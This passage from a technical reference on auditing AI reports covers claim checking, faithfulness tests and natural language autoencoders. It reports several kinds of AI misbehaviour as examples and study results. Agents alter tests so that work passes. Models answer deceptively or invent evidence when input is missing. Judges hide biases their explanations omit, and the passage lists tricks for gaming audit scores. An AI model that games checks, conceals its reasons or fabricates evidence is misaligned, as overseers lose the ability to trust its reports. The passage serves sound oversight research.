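| HallOumi-8B | 0.60 | not tested |

HallOumi's other version, which returns only a label, scored 0.43. The best prompted general-purpose models scored clearly higher, but others did poorly. GPT-4.1-nano was barely useful, given that a checker that flagged every claim would score 0.27. The detailed steps helped GPT-4o but made Claude Sonnet 4 worse, perhaps because the researchers had adjusted the prompt's format only for o1. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. An auditor should still test the prompt on the model that will be used, since the best prompt for one model can be the wrong choice for another.

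A high score also means little if the test contains few errors. In DEER's hand-labelled sample of 100 claims, 82 were supported and five were unsupported. The chosen checker was right on 77.0%, while answering "supported" every time would have scored 82%. Because of this imbalance, Han and colleagues made a second test by negating supported claims or changing their numbers. The checker scored 88.5% on that test, but a reversed meaning or an altered number is probably easier to notice than a subtle exaggeration.

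### Feelings, causes and motives

The claims in FECT resemble those of AI Analyst, a product of the software company Cresta that answers business questions about customer calls. One claim is that a customer chose a health plan because it covered a specific dentist. The customer never says so directly, but mentions a particular dentist and then asks to change plans.

When two people labelled such claims without guidance, they often disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.28. Shin and colleagues then wrote a guideline that separates the parts of a claim:

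1. Find explicit mentions of concrete things, such as the plan and the dentist.
2. Find explicit or implied evidence for descriptions, such as "specific".
3. Find implied evidence for feelings and preferences, such as "chose" or "frustrated".
4. Check the relationship separately, here whether the dentist was the reason for the choice.

A claim passes only if every part of it does. The guideline raised agreement (kappa) to 0.58. Kappa reached 0.82 only after the researchers removed claims on which people could reasonably disagree, 31 about feelings and 53 about relationships. One of these claims described a customer as frustrated, when the customer was "concerned" about a card that hadn't arrived. In another case, a customer was happy with a new plan's coverage but was also moving house, so the coverage may not have been the reason for the change.

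Removing these claims makes sense for a benchmark, which needs right answers, but an auditor can't ignore them. Of the 410 agreed claims, 15.9% were unsupported. Adding the 84 disputed claims would put the rate between 13.2%, if all of them count as supported, and 30.2%, if none do. An auditor should therefore label disputed claims separately and report the range.

The rule for implied evidence can affect a checker's verdicts as much as the choice of model. FECT's detailed prompt tells the checker to accept minimal evidence that a customer was annoyed. If a customer discusses a slow delivery and then asks how to file a complaint, the checker must conclude that the delivery annoyed them. That rule may suit a company looking for common complaints, but it would be far too lenient for checking an accusation that an agent or a person was deceptive.

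A stricter rule for claims about motive is to accept only what the record states or shows. The invented log supports "The agent wrote that the expected value looked wrong" but not "The agent changed the value because it looked wrong".

### Counts and "never" claims

If a report claims that agents refused in 12 of 200 runs and links to those 12, reading them can show that some weren't refusals, but it can't reveal refusals in the other 188. To check the count, the auditor has to define a refusal, label every run using that definition, and count the labels with a program. For claims that use words like "often" or "most", the auditor also has to set a threshold before counting.

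Labelling every run also introduces errors. A checker that wrongly flagged 2% of the 188 remaining runs would add about four refusals to the total, equal to a third of the reported number. If the count matters, a person should read the flagged runs and a random sample of the others.

The easiest way to check a "never" claim is to search for a counterexample. For claim 5 in the invented report, the checker looks for any message in which the agent mentioned changing a test. It should read the log in consecutive segments, so that it doesn't skip any messages, and return the number of any message that matches. Message 27 matches, so the claim is false. If nothing had matched, the claim would pass, and the auditor would record which messages the checker had read.

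Searching for the most relevant passages is still a good way to start, because it may find a counterexample quickly. But a counterexample may exist even if the search doesn't find one. The agent might have described the change without using the word "test", for instance by writing "updated the expected date".

### Combining the judgements

The unsupported-claim rate is the share of claims that lack support, but an organisation may also want a single verdict on whether to accept a report. The strictest rule requires every claim to pass. Under this rule, longer reports are more likely to be wrongly rejected, because the checker makes mistakes. If it rejects 5% of supported claims and its errors are independent, a report of 30 supported claims has only a 21% chance of acceptance.

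Magomere and colleagues apply the strict rule to short texts. For long answers, they take the harmonic mean of the checker's probabilities, which drops sharply if one value is low. If nine claims score 0.9 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary mean is about 0.8 but the harmonic mean is about 0.3, so the answer fails their threshold of 0.5.

Bouchard and colleagues compared several rules for combining claim scores and found that the ordinary mean tracked the accuracy of whole answers best. Using the lowest score instead reduced the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They defined an answer's accuracy as the average of its claims' grades, which favored averaging. They acknowledge that the lowest score may be better in high-risk uses, where any unsupported claim matters.

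For most audits, a list of the failed claims is more useful than a single verdict, because the reader can see whether the report contains a minor date error or a false accusation against the agent.

### Measuring omissions with a list of required facts

None of these steps measures coverage, which requires a list of facts the report should include. *TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check reports against such lists at scale. Its benchmark has 60 recurring tasks based on public data, such as weekly diesel prices and monthly crop stocks. In each period, an AI agent receives the data and earlier official reports, answers set questions and writes its own report. The benchmark withholds the newest official report and uses it, along with the data, to establish the correct answers.

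Each task has a fixed list of facts, called keypoints, that the report must convey. A language model marks each keypoint as conveyed (1 point), partly conveyed (0.5) or missing (0). A report that conveys three of five keypoints and part of a fourth scores 3.5/5, or 70%. Human annotators agreed with the model on 94.5% of these labels.

| GPT-5.4's reports | Coverage | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 98.7 | 96.1 |
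| Medium tasks | 76.8 | 96.6 |
| Hard tasks | 56.6 | 80.4 |
| All tasks | 77.3 | 91.2 |

Yao and colleagues found that agents sometimes gave a correct answer in the structured fields and then left it out of the report. On medium tasks, the reports failed to convey nearly a quarter of the required content, but an audit of claims alone would have found almost nothing wrong. The agents had seen the questions, so they knew what to cover.

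The faithfulness figures use a looser standard than the definition in this reference, because the checker counts general world knowledge as support. The checker also extracts at most ten claims from each report, so it may miss some errors in a long report.

In one published example, an agent reported that corn had the largest change in expected US stocks, although its own figures gave a change of 0.00% for corn, soybeans and wheat. The report still scored 100 for faithfulness. The published breakdown lists four extracted claims, including corn's change of 0.00%, but the splitter had dropped the word "largest", which made the original sentence false.

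The coverage score in the same example was also too high. The agent described world stocks as "loosening" when the correct answer was "stable", yet the report got full credit for that keypoint. Auditors should give credit only when the report states the fact correctly, or publish separate counts of mentions and correct mentions.

To apply the method to a log, someone who knows the task writes the list from the log. For a large set of logs, a language model could propose a list for a person to correct. That model should not be the component under audit, because the component would probably miss the same facts again.

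### Ways to game the score

Anyone who can change how a report divides into claims can change its score. The table applies three tricks to the invented report.

| Version of the report | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Unsupported-claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Claim 1 split into four parts, such as "There was a test file" | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| Ten trivial truths added to the original, such as "The log has messages" | 11 | 5 | 31% |
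| Claims 2–6 deleted | 1 | 0 | 0% |

How a report is split into units for grading can greatly change its score, even when nobody intends to cheat. Bouchard and colleagues graded the same biographies by Gemini 2.5 Flash by claim and by sentence. They found 72% of claims correct but only 46% of sentences, since one error makes a whole sentence wrong. They excluded subjective claims only from the claim count, so the choice of unit doesn't explain the entire gap. The verdicts of two grading models agreed more closely on claims than on sentences (kappa of 0.78–0.84 against 0.63–0.70), which is a good reason to count claims. An audit has to specify which unit it used, because the two rates are different measures.

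Trivial claims can inflate a score just as effectively. *Core* (2024) points out that a biography of Joe Biden could get a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. Its remedy is to count only informative claims that aren't duplicates. Someone still has to define "informative" beforehand, or an auditor who wants a particular result can discard inconvenient claims.

A report can also do better in an audit by making fewer claims, and this trick is the hardest to object to because it can be good practice. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the half of the claims with the lowest confidence scores from Gemini's biographies, the share of correct claims rose from 72% to about 90%. Readers of the shortened biographies could not tell what was missing. The researchers warn that such answers can seem more certain than they should, and their software keeps the original answer and the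 removed claims for inspection.

Rewarding length creates the opposite problem. One of DEER's measures adds a point for every 15 supported or otherwise valid claims, up to a maximum of ten points at 136 claims. The count includes some claims that the checker never verifies because they need no outside evidence, so a system could gain points by adding obvious statements.

A fixed list of required facts is harder to exploit, because padding a report or splitting its claims doesn't cover any more of the list. But a component that knows the list can report only those facts and ignore everything else. The auditor should therefore hide the list from the component and change it from time to time.

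The number of unsupported claims per report is also worth publishing beside the rate. In the table, splitting and padding leave this number at five, and it falls only when the false claims are gone.

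## Testing whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

As GPT-5.2's answer to the moral dilemma showed, a report can agree with its source record and still give a false reason for its verdict. Suppose a scanner reads the invented log of the coding agent and writes, "I flagged this log because the agent changed a test's expected value after the test failed three times." The log supports both facts. But suppose the log also has a header that names the model behind the agent, and the scanner flags nearly every log from that model. The stated reason is then false. The scanner will flag innocent logs from that model and may miss tampering by other models.

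In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasons, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, for example when a judge relies on a program's reasons for predicting that someone will reoffend. They also argue that people can't judge faithfulness by reading explanations, because anyone who already understood the model wouldn't need one. A test of faithfulness also shouldn't depend on knowing the right answer, since an auditor needs the real reasons for wrong verdicts too.

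The auditor therefore has to experiment by changing the input and checking whether the verdict changes. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two faults that such experiments can find. An explanation is unsound if it cites a factor that did not influence the answer, and incomplete if it omits one that did. The scanner's explanation above is incomplete, and also unsound if the edit to the test did not influence the verdict.

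### Deleting the cited evidence

A deletion test has four steps:

1. Run the component several times on the unchanged record, to see how much its verdict varies by chance.
2. Delete the passages that the report cites, and run it again.
3. As a control, restore those passages, delete the same number of uncited passages of similar length, and run it again.
4. Give the component only the cited passages.

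If f(x) is the probability that the component assigns to its verdict on record x, two measures summarise the results:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the cited passages)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(the cited passages alone)

If the cited passages produced the verdict, comprehensiveness should be much larger than the change in the control, and sufficiency should be close to zero. The control is needed because any deletion shortens the record and may leave confusing gaps.

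In an invented example, a scanner has flagged 100 logs for test tampering and cited messages in each. The auditor runs steps 2 and 3 five times each on every log and takes the majority verdict for each step.

| After deleting cited messages | After deleting uncited messages | Logs | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag disappears | Flag remains | 54 | The verdict depended on the cited messages |
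| Flag disappears | Flag disappears | 6 | The verdict is fragile, so the test reveals little about the reasons |
| Flag remains | Flag disappears | 2 | Something uncited mattered more |
| Flag remains | Flag remains | 38 | The verdict did not need the cited messages |

Deleting the cited messages removed 60 flags, compared with eight in the control, so the citations are informative on the whole. The 38 logs in the last row need step 4 because they may contain further evidence of tampering. When the scanner is given only the cited messages, it still flags 23 of these logs, which is consistent with its stated reason. In the other 15, the cited messages are neither necessary nor sufficient for the flag. The auditor notices that all 15 projects have "exploit" in their names, though none of the scanner's reports mentioned the project's name. Removing that word clears 12 of the flags.

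*SAE-Audit* (2026) reports a test like this on two language models that made predictions about clinical trials from 250 protocols. Each model had to support its prediction with up to five verbatim quotations. For 37% of the protocols, deleting the evidence that deepseek-v4-flash had cited left its predicted probability of trial completion exactly the same. Models often give round probabilities, which could hide small effects, but evidence with so little influence can hardly be the main reason for a prediction. A simpler predictor, which adds up the contributions of a set of concepts, unsurprisingly gave more faithful explanations, since its explanation lists the largest terms in its calculation.

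*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports more favourable results for a model that screens prompts for unsafe content and cites the words that justify its verdict. Deleting the first cited passage lowered the probability the model gave to "unsafe", and deleting two, three or all of the cited passages lowered it further.

Even when the cited factors affect the verdict, their order may not match their importance. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (2026) had models cite three features and compared the order of the features with their measured effects. The average correlations ranged from 0.014, which is almost no relationship, to 0.755. Claude Sonnet 5's order matched the sufficiency of the features it cited much better in prompt monitoring (0.698) than in a task about advisor recommendations (0.273). An auditor should therefore test the component on its actual task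 before treating the first reason listed as the main one.

### Changing one fact

When a fact is hard to delete without making the record meaningless, an auditor can change it instead. A loan application needs a loan length, for example, so the auditor might change 48 months to 18 and compare the verdicts and explanations before and after. If the verdict changes and the new explanation reflects the shorter term, the explanation has changed along with the verdict. If the verdict changes but neither explanation mentions the term, the explanations are incomplete. If the verdict stays the same although the original explanation called the term decisive, that explanation was probably unsound.

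The explanation can also change while the verdict stays the same. *Faithful or Fabricated?* measures this by having a model compare the same two summaries with no labels, with true labels, with swapped labels and with an uninformative badge. It then measures how much the wording of the explanation changes in cases where the verdict did not.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system that automatically looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses, mostly to real user prompts, and then edits the prompts to find out what causes it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B told a user that randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 9, when it returns 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named "max" and "min", which suggest the limits of a range. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the number of responses with the error from 26 of 30 to one.

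Several of CHIVE's rules would also suit an audit. It samples 30 responses for each version of a prompt, so that one unusual answer doesn't decide the result. An edit counts as having an effect only if it changes the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as having none if the change is at most 15. Karvonen and colleagues exclude results in between, edits that change several things at once, and behaviour that shifts for no apparent reason, such as a story's protagonist changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial rewording. A full investigation costs about $1–2.

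CHIVE also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but many of these explanations are probably partly wrong or miss an important cause. Karvonen and colleagues therefore use only the measured effects of the edits to decide which claims are true. An auditor who asks a language model to investigate a component should do the same.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* describes another experiment, which changes the verdict and leaves the evidence alone. It forced a wrong verdict on LLaDA, the model that can fill in its answer in any order, and let LLaDA write the justification. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the forced verdict and supported the right one. In another 37%, it defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic, and in 13% with invented facts.

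### Cues that the explanation leaves out

An auditor can also add a cue that should not affect the verdict and check whether the component follows it without mentioning it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues planted cues, such as a suggested answer, in prompts to language models that reason step by step. They found that the models often followed a cue but left it out of their written reasoning.

Later models disclose more. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that models trained to reason at length mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models. *Lie to Me* (2026) examined 10,276 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

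These rates depend heavily on how acknowledgements are graded. A different grading method in the same study gave an average of 82.6% and raised one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, from 56.9% to 80.2%. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) compared an automated grader with human judgements on 100 cases. The grader agreed with the humans in 80% of cases but found only 31% of the acknowledgements they identified. The published error figures imply that about 16 cases contained an acknowledgement, so always answering "no" would have scored about 84%.

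The paper also argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Leaving out the hint doesn't prove that the stated reasons are false, since they may have influenced the answer along with the hint. But the explanation is still incomplete, and the missing factor may be the important one for an audit.

Language models that act as judges are closer to most analysis components, because they return a verdict with a short reason. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) asked six of these models to choose the better of two texts, one labelled as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, then swapped the labels. The table gives results for five of the judges. "Shift" is the percentage-point change in how often the judge picked the first text after the swap, and "mentions" is the share of explanations that referred to the date.

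| Judge | Factual answers: shift | Factual answers: mentions | Creative writing: shift | Creative writing: mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

The verdicts of the sixth judge, Claude 3 Haiku, shifted by 71 points on creative writing, and it never mentioned the date. Gemma and Qwen often mentioned the date when judging factual answers, but their verdicts shifted about as much as those of judges that didn't. A judge can therefore disclose a bias and still be affected by it. Disclosure is also unreliable, since both models almost never mentioned the date when judging creative writing. *The Silent Judge* (2025), which used similar labels, found no acknowledgements of them.

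All six judges are old models, and newer ones may disclose more. It is safer to remove dates, names and other labels from the record if the component doesn't need them, because labels it never receives can't affect its verdict.

### Predicting the verdict from the explanation

If an explanation gives the component's real criteria, it should help a reader predict the verdict on similar cases. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) tests this in two phases. The predictor first sees the original case, the model's answer and an altered case, and predicts the model's answer to the altered case. It then predicts again with the explanation added, and any gain in accuracy measures the explanation's contribution. Human predictors need clear instructions; for example, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* told participants to predict the model's answer, regardless of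 which answer they thought was correct.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied the test to 18 models and 7,000 altered cases about health, business and ethics, with five other models as predictors. Its measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanations achieved:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, for example, the normalised gain is 0.06 ÷ 0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%, so each model's explanations helped on average. By subject, the gain ranged from 6.0% on moral dilemmas to 42.8% on diabetes. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading: all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them.

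The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These substitutes produced gains of 28.0–33.2%, compared with 30.2–35.9% for the models' own explanations. The researchers see the difference as evidence that models have some special knowledge of themselves. But most of the benefit came from information that another model could infer from the case and the answer, so a good score is only weak evidence that an explanation gives the actual cause of the answer. The study also covers ordinary tasks, where the models had no clear incentive to hide their reasons.

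### Withholding the input

The most basic test is to remove the whole record and keep the instructions. If the component still describes a finding, the finding can't have come from the record.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a test of this kind that removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The reasoning model o3 answered deceptively 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version, which OpenAI had rewarded for admitting when it could not complete a task. When OpenAI made a browsing tool return errors, the deception rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5's reasoning version.

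Four months later the problem was worse again. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives rates for missing images under two kinds of instruction:

| Output instructions | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, such as "Only output an integer" | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI attributes the increase partly to the strict instructions, which don't allow the model to report that the image is missing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate also rose under lenient instructions. Still, any component with a fixed output format should have a value that means "no data received".

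Models also invent evidence when images are missing. In *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues asked leading models about images in 20 categories without attaching any. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average, and most did so 90–100% of the time when the prompt included instructions common in AI evaluations. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose patients from nonexistent scans, heart tracings and skin photographs, repeating each request 200 times. Its most common diagnoses included melanoma and a severe type of heart attack. In *Probing Vision-Language Understanding through the Visual Entailment Task* (2025), a model given a completely black image wrote that the "visual evidence directly supports" a statement about a man washing dishes.

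A good accuracy score does not rule out this fault. When Asadi and colleagues removed the images from six benchmarks, models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. A small text-only model trained on a set of chest X-ray questions outscored radiologists on new questions from the same set, because the wording gave clues to the answers. The researchers suggest comparing a component's answers with and without the input. If the answers hardly differ, the component isn't relying on that input.

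The comparison should allow for guessing. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered correctly without the image on 2,190 of 4,751 questions (46.1%). On multiple-choice questions the figure was 61.0%, but five models guessing at random would have reached 69.9%. The 17.5% on other open-ended questions is more informative, since random guesses there would rarely be correct.

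Auditors should also repeat the test for each kind of question. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that, without images, Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 questions about spatial relationships but only 21 of 700 questions about counting. Three other models refused none. To test a log scanner, the auditor could ask every question it normally answers, first with an empty log and then with one cut off before the relevant events.

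### Objections to these tests

Critics of these tests object that edited inputs may be unnatural. If messages are missing from a log, the component may react to the gap more than to the loss of evidence. The control deletion detects some of these reactions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* avoids invented edits by using real records that differ from the original in at most two features. It notes that an earlier method of editing breast cancer records produced medically inconsistent ones. But when two features differ, the auditor can't tell which one changed the verdict. A sensible compromise is to isolate a cause with small edits and then look for the same pattern in unedited records.

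A deletion test can also miss real reasons when several are present. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently. If a log contains two clear admissions of tampering, either may be enough for a flag, so deleting one changes nothing even if the component used both. Auditors can reduce this problem by deleting all the cited passages together, by testing whether those passages are enough by themselves, or, if they have access to the model, by intervening on its activations. An unchanged verdict after deletion shows only that the verdict did not need the deleted evidence, not that the component ignored it. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks, because any explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and will fail on some inputs.

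A stated reason can be useful even if it did not produce the verdict. If a scanner flags a log because of the project's name but cites a real edit to a test, the reader still finds the tampering. But usefulness is not evidence of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for models that explain people's choices, arguing that a good prediction or a plausible rationale should be credited only as such, not as an explanation of the decision.

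A mismatch between the stated reason and the actual cause of a verdict matters for some uses of an explanation and not others. If a component reports that a log was tampered with, a reader who opens the log and confirms the tampering can act on it, whatever prompted the flag. A refused loan applicant can't check the stated reason in that way, and may act on a false one and be refused again.

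## Auditing reports about a model's internal activations

Reports about a language model's activations are harder to check than reports about a log, which a reader can open. Activations are lists of numbers that nobody can read, and often no other evidence can settle a claim about them. Anthropic acknowledges this problem with natural language autoencoders, the tools introduced earlier for describing activations.

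Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, distinguishes claims about the text the model was processing, claims about the activation itself, and claims about the model's wider processing, such as what it plans or intends. An auditor can check claims about the text against the text itself, but most safety questions concern plans and intentions. The auditor can partly check claims about what the model expects to come next by having the model continue the text several times and comparing the continuations with the claim.

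Suppose an auditor takes an activation from the end of message 24 in the invented coding log, just after the agent has changed the test's expected value. A tool describes the activation in four claims.

| Claim in the description | What the auditor can compare it with | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The text is about a function that parses dates. | The log | Supported |
| 2. The user is a student with a deadline. | The log, which mentions neither | Unsupported |
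| 3. The model expects to run the tests next. | Several continuations from message 24 | Depends on the continuations |
| 4. The model believes that the original expected value was right. | No readable record | Needs indirect evidence |

The unsupported-claim rate for claims about the text is 1/2. Claim 3 needs a separate rate because the evidence for it is different. Claim 4 should not count as supported or unsupported, since the lack of information in the log about the model's belief doesn't refute the claim. The auditor should instead report the number of such claims and any indirect evidence for them.

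### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder of this kind consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train the pair in repeated rounds:

1. They run text through the model under study and copy the activation h at one token, from a middle-to-late layer. They rescale h to a length of 1.
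2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description z, usually a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor reads z, without seeing h or the original text, and produces a rebuilt activation ĥ.
4. Training adjusts both models to bring ĥ closer to h.

The loss is the average squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations. Researchers usually convert it into the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

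loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

FVE = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the tool does no better than always guessing the average, and 1 means perfect reconstruction. For example, if guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the tool's error is 0.2, the FVE is 0.6.

Untrained copies can't do this, because the verbaliser has never received an activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with a "warm start". They gave passages of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it what a language model would be thinking about where each passage stopped. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This stage typically gives an FVE of 0.3–0.4.

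The second stage is reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The verbaliser writes descriptions and receives a higher reward when the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from them more accurately. Meanwhile, the reconstructor trains on the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its earlier style, which helps keep the text readable. The finished tools for three Claude models reached an FVE of 0.6–0.8.

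Neither stage requires the descriptions to be true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not whether it describes the activation correctly. Similarly, a library shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot.

The tools also take a lot of compute to run. They use about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing the activation at every token becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens. Auditors of a long log therefore have to sample positions, and should report which ones they read.

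### How often the descriptions are wrong about the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the claims they could check. They ran the tool for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary text, such as a passage about Korean history. Claude Haiku 4.5 then extracted the claims about the text, sorted them by specificity and judged whether the text supported them.

| Kind of claim | Example | Supported by the text |
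|---|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns historical records of the Joseon dynasty | 64% |
| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure named Jungjong | 28% |
| Detail | An alleged quotation from the text | 24% |

The judge made some mistakes, so these rates are approximate. Most of the false claims were related to the subject of the text, which makes them harder to notice. In one case, the passage was about Korean historical records, and the tool named a specific historical source that the passage did not mention.

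An auditor should publish separate rates for themes, entities and details, because an overall rate depends on how many claims of each kind a description contains. If a description contained equal numbers of each, 39% of its claims would have support. If it contained four themes for every one entity and one detail, 51% would, even though the tool would be no more accurate on any of the three kinds.

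Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, audited four tools that Anthropic had released for open models. They also trained new tools, some by the same method and others by a modified method called Flow-NLA. Their checker, a DeepSeek model, split each description into claims and compared each claim with the text. The table gives the share of claims that the text contradicted or did not support.

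| Model under study | Released tool | New tool, same method | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | – | – |

These rates may include some claims about what the model expects next, which can't be checked against the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* avoids this by sorting claims into three groups: claims about the text, claims about what comes next, and claims that nobody can check. It calculates accuracy only for the first group. But many of the errors Lek and colleagues found were plain inventions. For example, when a text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, one description gave three different wrong names.

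The descriptions were still informative. A model that read only the description could pick the true continuation of the text from ten options at least 95% of the time. Therefore, even if a description helps someone predict the text, an auditor can't infer that its claims are true.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved. The two groups studied different models with different judges, which may explain the disagreement, but neither found that better reconstruction made the claims more accurate. Flow-NLA changes the reward to favor descriptions that narrow down the range of possible activations, even when they don't improve the single best guess. It kept most of the gain in usefulness with fewer unsupported claims, but well over half of its claims still lacked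 support.

### Repetition and deletion as signs of a true claim

Many specific claims are false, so auditors need a way to tell which ones deserve attention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested two signals on claims whose truth they could check.

The first signal was recurrence. The researchers ran the tool on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token also appeared at earlier positions. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. In practice, they rely on this signal and favor themes over details.

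Judging a claim by whether it recurs can mislead when the state it describes is brief. With the rigged calculator tool described earlier, references to deception appeared only at the token where Claude gave its misreported answer. The researchers inferred that the model registered the discrepancy at that point but had not planned to deceive. A rule that discarded every unrepeated claim would have removed this finding. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* reports the same difficulty in tests on Qwen3-8B. Descriptions of models trained to hide a secret word mentioned the word far more often at the start of the reply than elsewhere, while signs that the model had invented a fact were about equally common throughout the invented passage.

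The second signal was how much deleting a claim worsened the rebuilt activation, as it should if the reconstructor relies on that claim. Deleting true claims worsened the activation more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. But the results for individual texts were noisy, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim.

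Denamganaï measured how weak the reconstruction check can be, using a released tool for Qwen2.5-7B and 40 conversations. The correct description produced a closer match to the activation than a description of another conversation in all 320 comparisons. Another model then changed a single claim in each description, for example by replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original beat these altered versions only 60.2% of the time, and the margin of error included the 50% expected from guessing. Changing one claim increased the reconstruction error by an average of 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim increased it by 1.78 degrees.

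This experiment probably makes the reconstructor look somewhat worse than it is. Denamganaï treated the tool's original description as true, but Lek and colleagues found that 92.6% of the claims made by a released tool for the same model lacked support. Some comparisons may therefore have been between two false claims, where no checker could do better than chance.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar conclusion by changing specific claims one at a time. The reconstruction depended on only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The 2% figure is a lower bound because the method is insensitive. A related control recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Reconstruction survived paraphrasing but collapsed when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it relies on the gist.

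The reconstructor can also rely heavily on a false claim. Dingeto trained small autoencoders on artificial texts whose content was known exactly. In all five runs with standard training, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, in which the verbaliser used false wording that the reconstructor had learned to interpret. Such wording would score as important in a deletion test. Dingeto exposed the codes by replacing the reconstructor with one trained separately from the pair. The replacement still relied on the true claims but made little use of the coded ones.

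The larger tools show little sign of private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) fell only slightly. An auditor can easily repeat these tests, but passing them shows only that the reconstructor relies on the descriptions' ordinary meaning, not that the descriptions are true.

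### An autoencoder that started from false descriptions

Another experiment tested how much the truth of the descriptions depends on the warm start. Researchers used Anthropic's released code to train autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B. One started from Claude's normal summaries. Another started from text Claude wrote after being told to work out the important features of each passage and then write something related but false. For example, when given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textiles, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages.

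After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims on 1,000 new passages. The researchers called a claim "plausible" if it was true of the text, because they could not tell whether it was true of the activation.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

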